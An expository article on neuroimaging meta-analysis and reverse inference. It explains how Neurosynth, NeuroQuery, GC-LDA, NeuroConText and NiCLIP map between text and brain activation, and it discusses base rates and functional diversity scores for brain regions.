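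A share of 3.5% is realistic, since the Neurosynth home page shows a map based on 516 studies of pain, 3.6% of its database. Most terms are rarer, so using their real frequencies as priors would make nearly all the posteriors tiny. Yarkoni and colleagues chose the even prior of 0.5 to make common and rare terms comparable. NBCLab calls 0.5 "a poor prediction" of how likely a mental process is, but accepts the resulting numbers as measures of effect size. Dividing one of these posteriors by one minus itself gives the likelihood ratio, so a posterior of 0.67 means a ratio of 2, and 0.8 means 4.

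Neurosynth's page for each brain location is easy to misread on this point. According to the page, a posterior of 0.8 for "emotion" would mean that 80% of the studies reporting activation there use the word. But the page also notes that the posterior assumes an even prior, so this explanation would be correct only if half the studies in the database used the word. For a term as common as the one in the example, a posterior of 0.8 would correspond to about 13% of the studies reporting activation there.

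The posterior also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose a term appears in only 20 studies and four of them report activation at the voxel, while 10% of other studies do. The posterior is again 67%, but the z-score is 1.5, which could easily be chance. To reduce this problem, Yarkoni and colleagues added two imaginary studies to each group, one with activation at the voxel and one without, so that a rare term with no activations doesn't get a posterior of exactly zero. They also hid the posterior wherever the association test wasn't significant. The website's developers recommend paying more attention to the z-scores. A user who wants to know how selective a region is needs both numbers, since the z-score shows whether there is a difference and the posterior shows roughly how large it is.

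For some years the website called its two z-score maps "forward inference" and "reverse inference". The 2011 paper had used these names, accurately, for maps of the probabilities P(active | term) and P(term | active). The z-scores come from significance tests, which don't give either probability. The developers now say that using the names for z-score maps was a mistake, and they have renamed the maps after the tests. Probability maps are still available through the software, but the newer Neurosynth Compose platform turns them off by default because choosing a suitable prior is difficult.

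### How well the method worked in 2011

Yarkoni and colleagues first checked the maps for words whose brain regions were already known. The map for "amygdala" roughly matched the amygdala in a standard anatomical atlas, and the maps for "faces", "places" and "words" highlighted the areas of visual cortex that earlier research had linked to each.

They then tested whether loose labeling had distorted the map for pain. They ran a conventional meta-analysis of the 66 hand-checked studies that compared pain with a resting baseline. Across the brain, its results correlated at 0.84 with Neurosynth's automatic map, which is reassuring given how many of the automatically collected peaks had failed the check. However, the 66 studies came from Neurosynth's own database, so the two maps shared some of their data. Both were also maps of consistent activation, so the comparison doesn't show that the automatic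 method measures selectivity as well as a careful coder would.

In the most ambitious test, the team used a naive Bayes classifier to guess a study's topic from its peaks alone. For each candidate term, the classifier uses how often studies with that term activate each voxel to calculate the probability of the new map's value there. It multiplies these probabilities across all voxels and chooses the term with the highest result. The team selected 25 common terms and had the classifier decide between two at a time. It was right 72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It distinguished "pain" from every other term with more than 74% accuracy, but couldn't separate "executive" from "working memory" better than chance. Those two terms appear in much the same articles, so the failure may be due to overlapping labels as much as to similar brain activity.

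The classifier also classified 281 brain maps of individual people from studies outside the database. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of maps of each kind that it recognized, and specificity is the share of all other maps that it did not assign to that kind. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of its answers that were right.

| What the map compares | Maps | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers that were right |
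|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-back task with rest (working memory) | 94 | 94% | 80% | about 70% |
| Negative with neutral pictures (emotion) | 108 | 70% | 86% | about 76% |
| Intense with mild heat (pain) | 79 | 65% | 98% | about 93% |

The classifier missed a third of the pain maps, but nearly all the maps it labeled "pain" were pain maps. It recognized almost all the working-memory maps, partly because it applied that label too often. Scan quality also mattered. The classifier recognized 80% of the maps from one of the three pain studies, which had many more trials per person, compared with 47% from the other two.

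These results were impressive for a program that had learned only from published tables. But the classifier had to choose only among working memory, emotion and pain, and every map belonged to one of the three. A researcher who finds an unexpected activation usually has many more possibilities to consider. Yarkoni and colleagues wrote that the system could distinguish only broad psychological categories and gave no basis for reading more specific thoughts or feelings.

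The classifier's probabilities also can't be taken literally, because it treats neighboring voxels as independent. Suppose 100 voxels in one cluster each favor pain by a factor of 1.1. If they all reflect the same underlying activity, the cluster should favor pain by a factor of little more than 1.1, but the classifier multiplies the 100 factors and gets nearly 14,000. This usually leaves the order of the terms unchanged, so the classifier can still pick the most probable one, but it greatly overstates that term's probability.

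### Decoding a whole map

Researchers who want to interpret their own map mostly use a simpler tool, Neurosynth's decoder. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics* (2026) describes the procedure. The user uploads a map to NeuroVault, a public repository for brain images. The map must cover the brain in MNI space and have no threshold applied, so that it has a value at every voxel, not just the significant ones. The decoder then compares it with the map for each term and lists the terms with the highest correlations. In a typical recent use, *Neurofunctional Correlates of Emotional Dysregulation* (2026) ran the maps from its own meta-analysis through Neurosynth's software to help interpret them.

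The correlation is a Pearson coefficient, r, calculated across voxels. It is close to 1 if the two maps are high and low in the same places, close to 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Because r measures only how similar the maps' spatial patterns are, dividing every value in a researcher's map by ten would not change it, although the activation might then be too weak to count as evidence.

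An r of 0.4 for "pain" therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance that the person was in pain. The calculation doesn't include a prior or how often similar maps appear when pain is absent. The coefficients for different terms don't have to add up to 1, and "pain", "painful" and "noxious" could all score 0.4 because their maps are nearly the same. Some term will also rank first even if the uploaded map is noise. To turn r into a likelihood ratio, a researcher would need to compare how often r reaches 0.4 in many maps from people known to be in pain and in many from people doing other things.

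Even so, the decoder uses more information than a test at one voxel. Two mental processes may both activate the insula but produce different patterns across the rest of the brain. The individual maps of working memory, emotion and pain differed enough for the classifier to do far better than chance, and a ranking by correlation can use the same differences. The decoder is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, which is the weak use of reverse inference that Calzavarini and Cevolani describe.

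### Neurosynth Compose and automated coding

The original website now holds 507,891 activations from 14,371 studies, and the database behind it dates from July 2018. The website once let users run their own analyses. The developers removed that feature because the results often made no sense and some users published them anyway.

Its successor is Neurosynth Compose, which Alejandro de la Vega, the project's leader, announced in 2023. Users choose the studies for a meta-analysis themselves, starting from NeuroStore, a collection that software has filled with coordinates. The tutorial on association tests describes NeuroStore as a "live" dataset of over 20,000 studies, and it has grown quickly. In *Neurosynth Compose*, Kent, Lee and colleagues (2026) count 37,648 studies and 1,345,780 coordinates, compared with about 4,200 studies in BrainMap. The software searches PubMed Central, a free archive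 of full articles, for new material every month.

Compose keeps the coordinates from different tables separate where it can, and users can sort them by contrast, correct errors and share the corrected version. This restores some of the hand coding that Neurosynth did without. An earlier site that asked experts to correct Neurosynth's records attracted few volunteers. Kent and colleagues expect Compose to do better because people have to check the studies anyway for their own meta-analyses. By the time of their article, users had added over 5,700 studies and edited over 5,400, a small part of the collection. Different users may code the same study differently, and Compose keeps all the versions.

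The calculations run on NiMARE, a free Python library that includes ALE, the association test and other methods. A user can compare a hand-picked set of studies with either the 2018 database or the live one. The tutorial uses a published meta-analysis of 864 contrasts involving social processing, such as thinking about other people. The uniformity test found consistent activation in many regions, including the insula. The association test no longer found the insula or parts of the frontal cortex, but it still found the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex. The chosen studies contributed only their relevant contrasts, while the studies in the comparison set contributed every coordinate they reported. The tutorial warns that simple comparisons of a task with rest may be overrepresented in the comparison set. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore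 come from the kind of contrast instead of from social thinking.

Language models might eventually supply labels as detailed as BrainMap's for a collection of this size. In June 2025 the team announced that models had extracted sample sizes, diagnoses, age ranges, tasks and scan types from more than 30,000 studies in NeuroStore, without first being trained on examples. According to Neurosynth, Compose displays these details to help users decide which studies to include.

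Turner and colleagues measured how accurate such coding can be. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the types of scan in 25 papers, copy out the scanner settings from 44, and find the participant groups in 30, with each group's size and a diagnosis chosen from 41 labels. The model scored between 0.91 and 0.97 against answers that the researchers had checked repeatedly, which was comparable to trained human annotators. Some of its apparent errors were not real errors. Earlier models had often invented diagnoses that weren't on the list.

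None of these jobs involved deciding which mental process a contrast isolates. BrainMap's coders make that judgment, which can't be made by counting words. It is harder than copying a scanner setting, because it depends on how two conditions differ and on a theory of what the task requires. Kent and colleagues plan to use language models to extract more of the methods and results and match them to standard vocabularies of mental processes, with researchers checking the output. In *NeuroConText*, Ghayem, Meudec and colleagues (2026) represent an article's text with a language model instead of word counts, and train a system to predict a brain map from that representation.

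## NeuroQuery: predicting a brain map from text

Neurosynth can analyze a term only if enough abstracts contain it, and many questions don't reduce to a single term. For example, a researcher who has compared reading pseudo-words, which are pronounceable but meaningless, with looking at consonant strings may want to know where similar studies found activity. Dockès, Poldrack and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping*, searched about 14,000 articles for the five main words in the description of such a contrast. Only 29 articles contained all five, and a conventional ALE meta-analysis of them found nothing at a realistic threshold.

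NeuroQuery makes predictions instead of testing terms. It takes any text, from one word to a whole article, and predicts where a study described by that text would report peaks. A forerunner, *Text to brain* (2018), framed the problem as turning an article's text into a probability density over the brain. One advantage of this approach is that researchers can check its predictions against articles the model has never processed.

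### The articles and the vocabulary

Dockès and colleagues downloaded about 149,000 articles and kept the 13,459 from which their software could extract coordinates, 418,772 peaks in all. Neurosynth's database is about the same size, and 8,692 articles are in both. NeuroQuery uses the full text of articles, which is about 20 times as long as the abstracts Neurosynth uses. The word "color" appears in 2,779 of NeuroQuery's articles, compared with 236 of Neurosynth's abstracts. NeuroQuery also seems to have fewer false coordinates. In 40 articles on which the two databases disagreed, the team found false coordinates in 3 of NeuroQuery's records and 20 of Neurosynth's. However, NeuroQuery treats every coordinate as MNI, without converting those in Talairach space.

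Neuroscientists have no agreed vocabulary, so the team merged several. They compared Neurosynth's terms with four expert-made lists, including the Cognitive Atlas, a catalog of mental processes and tasks. No list contained more than 30% of the terms in any other, and Neurosynth had only 14% of those in the Cognitive Atlas. Some of the mismatch comes from wording. PubMed's medical subject headings, for example, include "Dementia, Frontotemporal", which authors almost never write in that order. After adding the labels from 12 anatomical atlases and dropping very rare terms, the team had 7,547 terms, half of which still occur in fewer than 76 articles.

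### From words to a map

NeuroQuery represents a text by how often it uses each term, giving more weight to terms that few articles contain. This weighting is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight = (uses of the term / words in the text) × (1 − log(share of articles containing the term))

With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 1 for a term that nearly every article contains and about 5.6 for a term in 1% of them. The software calculates the weights separately for the title, abstract, keywords and body, then averages them, so a word in the title, which is short, counts for more than a word in the body.

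The software pools the peaks from all the tables in an article, places a bell curve about 9 mm wide on each peak, adds the curves and scales the total to 1. An article with 200 peaks therefore counts no more than one with ten, an adjustment that Neurosynth lacks. The resulting density shows where an article's peaks are concentrated, but not how many there are.

Ridge regression then connects the words to the densities. Let X be a table of term weights with one row for each article, and Y a table of densities at about 28,000 voxels. The regression looks for the coefficients B that minimize

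‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

The first part is the prediction error. The second part penalizes large coefficients, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each term has its own brain map, and the prediction for a text is a weighted sum of these maps. An article can therefore contribute even if it covers only part of a query. For example, only 22 articles contain both "face perception" and "dementia", but 1,703 contain at least one.

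Most terms predict the location of peaks poorly. "Attention", for example, predicts it less well than "auditory" because it has several meanings and a looser link to brain activity. After a first regression, the software adds up the squared coefficients in each term's map, adjusted for their uncertainty, and keeps the terms whose total is more than two standard deviations above the average. This leaves about 200 terms. A second regression uses only these and penalizes the weaker ones more heavily.

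The other 7,300 or so terms have no map of their own, so NeuroQuery borrows maps from related keywords, a step called semantic smoothing. It finds related terms from the company they keep in articles. Aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, may appear in too few studies to reveal a pattern in the peaks, but a handful of articles is enough to show that the word often occurs near "language". NeuroQuery measures these associations with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates X as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

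X ≈ UV

V describes 300 topics by the weight of each term, and U gives the weight of each topic in each article. Terms that are prominent in the same topics count as related. Scaling each term's associations to add up to 1 gives a table T, and the smoothing table is

S = 0.9 I + 0.1 T

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a query as it is. Nine-tenths of a term's weight stays where it was, and the rest is divided according to T. If q is the list of term weights in a query, the predicted map is

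ŷ = Bᵀ P Sᵀ q

Here S spreads the weights across terms, P keeps only the keywords, and B, from the second regression, turns their weights into a brain map.

Suppose a user enters "aphasia", which for this example is not a keyword. With invented associations, the calculation would go like this:

| Term | Association with "aphasia" (T) | Weight after smoothing | Weight after discarding non-keywords |
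|---|---|---|---|
| aphasia | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0 |
| language | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| speech | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| other non-keywords | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The prediction is 0.04 times the map for "language" plus 0.03 times the map for "speech". It uses only 7% of the query's weight, all of which comes from these neighboring terms. NeuroQuery then divides the prediction at each voxel by its estimated standard deviation to give a z-score. Halving both weights would halve the prediction and its standard deviation, so the z-score would stay the same. A map made entirely from neighboring terms can therefore look as strong as the map for a keyword. If "aphasia" were a keyword, its own map would have a weight of 0.92 and its neighbors would contribute little.

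### Testing the predictions

Dockès and colleagues split the articles at random 16 times, each time training the model on 90% of them and testing it on the remaining 1,300 or so. NeuroQuery's densities fitted the peaks in the test articles better than the densities from a plain ridge regression, Neurosynth (which isn't designed to combine the words of a whole document) or an earlier model, GC-LDA. The team also compared each predicted map with the article's real map and with that of another article chosen at random. The prediction was closer to the article's own map more than 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this success must come from anatomical words, since an article that keeps mentioning the insula probably reports peaks there. The researchers also ran a version of the test without such words, which they call "highly predictive".

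Another test checked whether the model could combine terms that never appeared together in its training articles. The team chose 1,000 pairs of terms, such as "distance" and "color", that occur together in 500 to 1,000 articles. For each pair, they removed every article containing both terms, retrained the model and predicted a map for the pair. The median correlation between the predicted map and the average map of the removed articles was 0.85. That is high, but a baseline would make it easier to interpret. Studies of all kinds report peaks in some of the same regions, so the average map of the whole database might also correlate well with the average maps of the removed articles.

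To find out how many articles a term needs, the researchers took 13 words with well-established maps, such as "language" and "reward", and erased each from more and more articles. NeuroQuery often needed only a dozen articles containing the word to produce something close to its original map, whereas Neurosynth typically needed hundreds. However, the choice of words probably favored NeuroQuery's smoothing, which borrows from related words. "Sentence" and "speech" remain in an article after "language" is erased, but a word that is rare in reality may not have such useful related words.

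The team also compared NeuroQuery with 19 maps that another project had made from whole brain images instead of peaks. They scored the match by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a voxel inside the reference region gets a higher value than a voxel outside it. NeuroQuery's median AUC was 0.80 with the project's original labels. Neurosynth didn't cover many of these labels, so the team replaced them with the nearest Neurosynth terms. Neurosynth then scored 0.83 and NeuroQuery 0.88. NeuroQuery is therefore only a little better on terms that both tools handle, and its main advantage is that it can handle many more terms.

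### When borrowed associations mislead

"Agnosia" means failing to recognize things, such as sounds or sights, despite intact senses. Most published research concerns visual agnosia, so NeuroQuery associates the word with "visual", "fusiform", "word" and "object". Because "agnosia" isn't a keyword, NeuroQuery combines the maps of such terms to produce its entire map, which highlights the visual system. Someone interested in auditory agnosia would get a plausible map that reflects visual agnosia instead. Nor should the map be treated as evidence that agnosia involves visual areas, since that result follows from which terms' maps were combined.

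The query "ADHD" fails differently. The terms most closely related to it, such as "hyperactivity" and "inattention", aren't keywords either, so NeuroQuery uses distantly related terms and produces a map that mostly highlights the cerebellum. The website warns that this map may be unreliable. It also lists the terms used to produce each map, which is the best way to spot a failure like "agnosia", where the map itself doesn't look wrong.

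*A Transformer-based Neural Language Model that Synthesizes Brain Activation Maps* (2022), which describes the rival model Text2Brain, reports that for the query "Move tongue", NeuroQuery put the peak too close to the area that controls the hand and added activity in the visual cortex. The paper suggests that the visual activity came from words about visual stimuli, which are common in descriptions of movement experiments.

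Adding maps can also produce a poor result even when every term has a good map. For example, NeuroQuery splits "visual sentence comprehension" into "visual" and "sentence comprehension", and the strong response of the primary visual cortex dominates the combined map. Dockès and colleagues say that all these failures are infrequent.

### Why the maps don't measure selectivity

NeuroQuery's maps are forward inferences because they predict where a study's peaks will be from a description of the study. The model subtracts the average density at each voxel, so a region that all kinds of studies report doesn't stand out in every map. But Dockès and colleagues stress that this is not a formal test of reverse inference. The map for "interoception" highlights the insula because studies that use the word tend to report peaks there, and the insula may well do many other things. The z-scores don't provide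 such a test either, because they measure uncertainty about a prediction, and thresholding them doesn't reject a simple null hypothesis.

Smoothing also creates a problem for estimating selectivity. NeuroQuery gives "calculation", "computation", "arithmetic" and "addition" similar maps, partly because it uses information about each term to estimate the maps of related terms. This is useful if the words are near-synonyms. But if a researcher wants to know whether a region distinguishes two related processes, the model may already have blurred the difference between them.

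Inverting the predictions would require a list of candidate descriptions, t₁ to tₖ, and a prior for each:

P(tᵢ | peaks) = P(peaks | tᵢ) × P(tᵢ) / [P(peaks | t₁) × P(t₁) + … + P(peaks | tₖ) × P(tₖ)]

NeuroQuery can estimate P(peaks | t), which the first test on unseen articles measured. To get P(t | peaks), the researcher has to supply the candidate descriptions and their priors. Suppose the candidates are interoception, with a prior of 0.1, and a memory task, with a prior of 0.9. If a study reports a single peak in the insula, where the predicted density is three times as high for interoception, the posterior for interoception is 0.25. With more peaks, multiplying their densities would make the result overconfident, as it was for Neurosynth's classifier, because peaks in the same article aren't independent. The researcher would also need to check the posteriors on studies whose topics are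 known, to see whether descriptions given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

### GC-LDA: a model that works in both directions

GC-LDA (generalized correspondence latent Dirichlet allocation) is a topic model whose topics include brain locations as well as words. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Correspondence-LDA Models (GC-LDA) for Identifying Functional Regions in the Brain*, fitted it to the abstracts and peaks of 11,362 articles in Neurosynth, and illustrated it with 200 topics. Each topic has a probability for every word and a region of the brain, described by one or two bell-shaped clouds. The model treats an article as if a random process had produced it:

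1. Draw a mixture of topics for the article.
2. For each peak, pick a topic from the mixture, then pick a location from that topic's region.
3. For each word, pick a topic with probability (Nₜ + γ) / (N + γT), then pick a word from that topic. Nₜ is the number of the article's peaks that came from topic t, N is the total number of peaks, and T is the number of topics.

The third step links the article's words to its peaks. Suppose 14 of an article's 35 peaks came from a language topic. With 200 topics and γ set at 0.01, as in the illustration, each word has a 38% chance of coming from that topic. If γ were zero, a topic that produced no peaks could not produce any words. Rubin and colleagues found that the model worked better with γ slightly above zero.

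Once fitted, the model can predict locations from words or words from locations. To decode a region, the software adds up P(topic | voxel) over the region's voxels, as NBCLab explains, and the topics with the most weight supply the words. Part of the left superior temporal sulcus, for example, belongs to both an auditory topic and a language topic, so activity there should give some weight to each. This decoding is closer to reverse inference than NeuroQuery's maps are, because it weighs each topic against the model's other topics as an explanation of the same activity. But the weights still depend on a prior, and NiMARE's *gclda_decode_map*, which decodes whole brain maps, applies no prior weighting to the topics unless the user provides it.

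GC-LDA's simple regions make its maps coarse. In tests by Dockès and colleagues, GC-LDA predicted the peaks of unseen articles better than chance but worse than plain ridge regression.

### Text-to-brain models since 2024

NeuroQuery counts words and ignores their order, so, like Neurosynth, it misses negations. NeuroConText instead passes an article in chunks through the language model Mistral-7B and averages the resulting lists of numbers. It then uses contrastive learning to train one network on texts and another on brain maps, so that an article's text and map get similar representations and mismatched pairs get different ones.

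In the first version, Meudec, Ghayem and colleagues (2024) gave the model the full text of an unseen article and had it rank 1,000 maps. The correct map was in the top ten 22.6% of the time, compared with 7% for NeuroQuery and 1% for guessing. Ridge regression with the same Mistral representations reached 14.9%, so about half of the improvement over NeuroQuery seems to come from replacing word counts with these representations, and the rest from contrastive training.

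In the 2026 version, Ghayem and colleagues found that NeuroConText, despite its better matching, was only about as good as NeuroQuery at predicting a map from a full article. It did worse on 196 short descriptions of contrasts, which are closer to what a researcher would type into a search box. They compared the top 5% of voxels in the predicted and real maps using the Dice score, which is 0% for no overlap and 100% for a perfect match. NeuroQuery scored 23% and NeuroConText 15%. When GPT-4o expanded the descriptions into imitation articles, NeuroQuery scored 24% and NeuroConText 21%.

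Ghayem and colleagues also argue that such models can recover activity missing from an article's table of peaks. The maps predicted from an article's text overlapped more with the regions it named than a map of its reported peaks did. But those names were in the models' input, and an article may discuss a region where the study found no activity. The researchers say the predictions are not new observations and should be used to generate hypotheses.

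NiCLIP uses contrastive learning to predict a mental process from a brain map. It has the components for reverse inference that NeuroQuery lacks. According to the braindec tutorial *NiCLIP*, the model compares a map with a list of tasks from the Cognitive Atlas and applies Bayes' rule, with a stated prior for each task. Peraza, Kent and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 23,000 articles. In their paper, *NiCLIP*, they report accurate predictions from group-averaged maps but weaker results for individual people.

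The tutorial also shows that the answer depends on the list of tasks. Users can restrict the list to tasks involving emotion, and the software rescales the priors to add up to 1. The posteriors then show only which emotion task fits best, even if the person was tapping a finger. The model derives the likelihoods from similarity scores multiplied by a constant, which the tutorial sets at 20, rather than from counts of how often each task produces a given pattern. If the software then exponentiates the scaled scores, as models of this type normally do, a difference of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the odds by about 7, and a different constant would give a different posterior.

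In *Open reviews* (2025), a peer reviewer of the preprint pointed out that NiCLIP didn't always beat GC-LDA, the older topic model. In one comparison, GC-LDA ranked the correct task in its top four 17.14% of the time, compared with 10.71% for NiCLIP. The reviewer also asked whether some training articles might have reported coordinates from the same brain scans used to test the model.

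## How often each region activates, and across how many tasks

All these methods of reverse inference depend on a region's base rate, P(active), which varies greatly between regions. Behrens, Fox and colleagues (2012), in *What is the most interesting part of the brain?*, mapped the peaks from 7,342 BrainMap contrasts published between 1985 and 2008. Activation frequency differed tenfold across the brain's gray matter. It was highest in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where it was 25% higher than in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Most other regions with at least half the pre-SMA's frequency, such as the insula and the intraparietal sulcus, respond in studies of attention and executive control. The exceptions were Broca's area and the hand area of the motor cortex, both on the left side only.

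The 3,489 studies in Neurosynth in 2011 showed a similar pattern, with the highest activation rates in frontal and parietal regions associated with attention and control. Yarkoni and colleagues excluded every voxel that was active in fewer than 3% of the studies (about 105) because the counts were too small for a reliable test.

The base rate limits how much a region's activity can reveal. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

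P(process | active) / P(process) = P(active | process) / P(active)

Since P(active | process) can't exceed 1, activity can multiply the probability of a process by at most 1 / P(active). That is a factor of 4 for a region active in 25% of studies, and 33 for one active in 3%. (The same limit applies to a language-model feature, with its firing density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as the base rate.)

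A region's base rate limits how much activity there can raise the probability of a process. Real regions fall well short of this limit because no process activates them every time. Poldrack's 20 mm cube around Broca's area had a base rate of 11.3%, so activity there could have raised the probability of language to at most 8.8 times its share of the database, but the actual figure was only 1.7 times.

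A high base rate can also change which part of a region looks most important. In studies of pain, Yarkoni and colleagues found the most consistent activation toward the front of the insula. The most selective activation was further back, because many other kinds of study also report activation at the front.

### Fingerprints and diversity scores

A base rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to study. If a region is active in 30% of attention studies and 5% of all others, its base rate is 17.5% in a database where half the studies concern attention, and 7.5% where a tenth do. Behrens and colleagues jokingly suggested that their map showed a bias toward cognitive experiments, then confirmed the bias using BrainMap's keywords.

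A region's functional fingerprint is the share of its activations that comes from each of several task domains, so it shows more than the base rate does. (*Behavioural profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities* uses the same method but calls it behavioural profiling.) In *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, Anderson and Pessoa (2011) sorted 1,138 experiments on healthy adults from the NICAM database into 11 domains and assigned the experiments' 7,408 peaks to 78 large regions and about a thousand small ones. They adjusted the counts so that domains with more experiments wouldn't dominate.

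Their diversity score measures how far a fingerprint is from an even spread. If pᵢ is the share in domain i and k is the number of domains, they calculate

DV = √[ Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)² / k ]

and rescale 1 − DV to run from 0, when all activations are in one domain, to 1, when they are spread equally. Shannon entropy is another way to measure the spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing the entropy H by ln k also gives a score from 0 to 1. *Multimodal measures of spontaneous brain activity reveal both common and divergent patterns* uses this normalized entropy to measure how evenly each mouse cortical region's membership is spread across networks.

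The two fingerprints below come from Anderson and Pessoa. One is for the left inferior temporal cortex, a large region. The other is for a small patch of the right supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe. Only nine experiments activated this patch. The last two rows are calculated from the shares.

| | Left inferior temporal cortex | Patch of right supramarginal gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.34 | 0 |
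| Explicit memory | 0.12 | 0 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Vision | 0.07 | 0 |
| Emotion | 0.06 | 0 |
| Performing actions | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Imagining actions | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Attention | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hearing | 0.02 | 0 |
| Inhibiting actions | 0 | 0 |
| Anderson and Pessoa's diversity score | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Equivalent number of equally common domains | 7.3 | 3.6 |

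For the supramarginal patch, H is −(0.42 ln 0.42 + 0.27 ln 0.27 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.11 ln 0.11), or 1.28. Dividing by ln 11 (2.40) gives 0.53. Raising e to the power of H gives 3.6, so the patch is as diverse as a region that divides its activations equally among 3.6 domains. The two scores rank the regions in the same order, but they differ by 0.13 for the inferior temporal cortex, so scores from different formulas shouldn't be compared.

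The large regions had an average diversity of 0.70. These are three of the most diverse and the three least diverse:

| Region | Experiments | Diversity | Posterior / prior | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right inferior parietal cortex | 192 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Left superior frontal cortex | 400 | 0.88 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Left rostral middle frontal cortex | 208 | 0.86 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Left amygdala | 25 | 0.42 | 6.6 | 15 |
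| Left temporal pole | 7 | 0.38 | 6.6 | 15 |
| Right transverse temporal cortex | 23 | 0.36 | 6.5 | 14 |

The fourth column shows the factor by which activity in a region raises the probability of the region's most common domain, from a prior of 1 in 11. Anderson and Pessoa call this ratio a Bayes factor and conclude that activity usually offers weak to moderate evidence. But they divide the posterior probability by the prior probability, whereas the Bayes factor in Jeffreys's scale is a ratio of odds. With this prior, their ratio cannot exceed 11. The last column converts their ratio to a likelihood ratio, and the least diverse regions then reach the "strong" band.

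Those high ratios are probably overestimates. Anderson and Pessoa chose the best domain for each region after looking at the data, which inflates the ratios most in regions with few experiments, where chance can easily make one domain stand out. Having few experiments also lowers a region's diversity score. Five experiments can cover at most five domains, so a region with five can't score above 0.65, however unselective it is. Across the large regions, diversity correlated at 0.50 with the number of experiments. Anderson and Pessoa expected a correlation, since diverse regions should be active more often, but they didn't know whether more data would raise the scores of the other regions.

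This problem is worse for the 595 small regions with enough data to score. Their average diversity was 0.52, but each was active in only 11 experiments on average. Even so, only two were active in a single domain, which for both was performing actions. Both lie in the strips of cortex that control movement and sense touch. The most diverse small region, in Broca's area, was active in 15 experiments from eight domains.

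Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, extended the approach to networks. Some networks consisted of regions with similar characteristics, but others were quite mixed, so a region's network doesn't always predict its fingerprint well.

### Brain regions and journal prestige

Behrens and colleagues also tested whether, as neuroscientists commonly suspect, studying a fashionable part of the brain helps an article get into a prestigious journal. They related activity at each voxel to the impact factors of 155 journals (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's recent papers), controlling for publication date.

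Activity in a part of the fusiform gyrus associated with faces had one of the strongest links to high-impact journals. Activity in the amygdala, anterior insula, anterior cingulate and parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, all of which researchers have associated with emotion, was also strongly linked to these journals. The secondary somatosensory area, which processes touch, had the strongest link to low-impact journals, followed closely by the supplementary motor area. Studies reporting activity in these two regions appeared in journals with an average impact factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for the regions most strongly linked to high-impact journals.

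The keywords showed a similar pattern, so editors may be responding more to a study's topic than to the location of its peaks. Behrens and colleagues offer two other innocent explanations. Journals with looser word limits may give authors room to report their basic contrasts, and the most popular human experiments may be those hardest to do in animals.

If prestigious journals prefer studies of emotion, a database that includes them will contain more such studies, which raises the amygdala's base rate. But if they prefer the emotion studies that found amygdala activity, P(active | emotion) will also be too high, and the amygdala will look more selective for emotion than it is. The analysis can't distinguish these two explanations. The choice of journals can therefore affect a region's apparent selectivity. The 2011 version of Neurosynth concentrated on journals that published many imaging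 studies, so it left out *Science*, *Nature* and *Nature Neuroscience*.

### Why some regions activate in so many tasks

A region may have a high base rate because it performs a general-purpose operation that many tasks need. It may instead contain several specialized groups of neurons that a scanner can't separate, or respond to the arousal and effort that most tasks involve. Researchers may also report it more readily than other regions. Whether better data would improve reverse inference depends on which explanation is right. Finer measurements could separate specialized groups of neurons, but they wouldn't make a general-purpose region selective.

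Reporting habits clearly have some effect on base rates. Gorgolewski, Varoquaux and colleagues (2015), in *NeuroVault.org*, calculated base rates from whole statistical maps, which don't depend on which peaks authors put in a table. They began with 678 maps uploaded to the NeuroVault repository and counted a voxel as active if its t or z statistic exceeded 3. The visual cortex was active much more often than in Neurosynth. They suggest that many of the uploaded maps compare a task with staring at a cross, whereas articles mostly report comparisons between two tasks, which cancel out the effect of seeing the stimuli.

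The front of the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate (a region whose selectivity for pain is disputed) remained among the most frequently active regions in the whole maps, so their high base rates can't be due only to how authors choose peaks for their tables. But the uploaded maps reflect which tasks researchers chose and which maps they shared.

Small samples also distort base rates. Yarkoni (2010) points out that with 15 to 20 participants and a strict threshold, most studies detect only a fraction of the true effects, which makes activation look more selective than it is. Suppose two regions respond in every task, but a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting the stronger response and a 20% chance of detecting the weaker one. The regions' recorded base rates will differ fourfold even though they are equally unselective. Part of the tenfold range that Behrens and colleagues found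 could arise this way.

The argument for a general-purpose process starts with the similarity of results across tasks. *On the existence of a generalized non-specific task-dependent network* compares nine studies from one laboratory in Bergen, each with a different task and different participants. The tasks activated much the same regions, including parts of the frontal lobes and the intraparietal sulcus. Yarkoni and colleagues suggest that the common element is sustained attention or goal-directed processing. Anderson and Pessoa note that a diverse region might still perform one specific operation that many kinds of task require. Its fingerprint would then look unselective because the domains are categories of task, and tasks in many categories use that operation.

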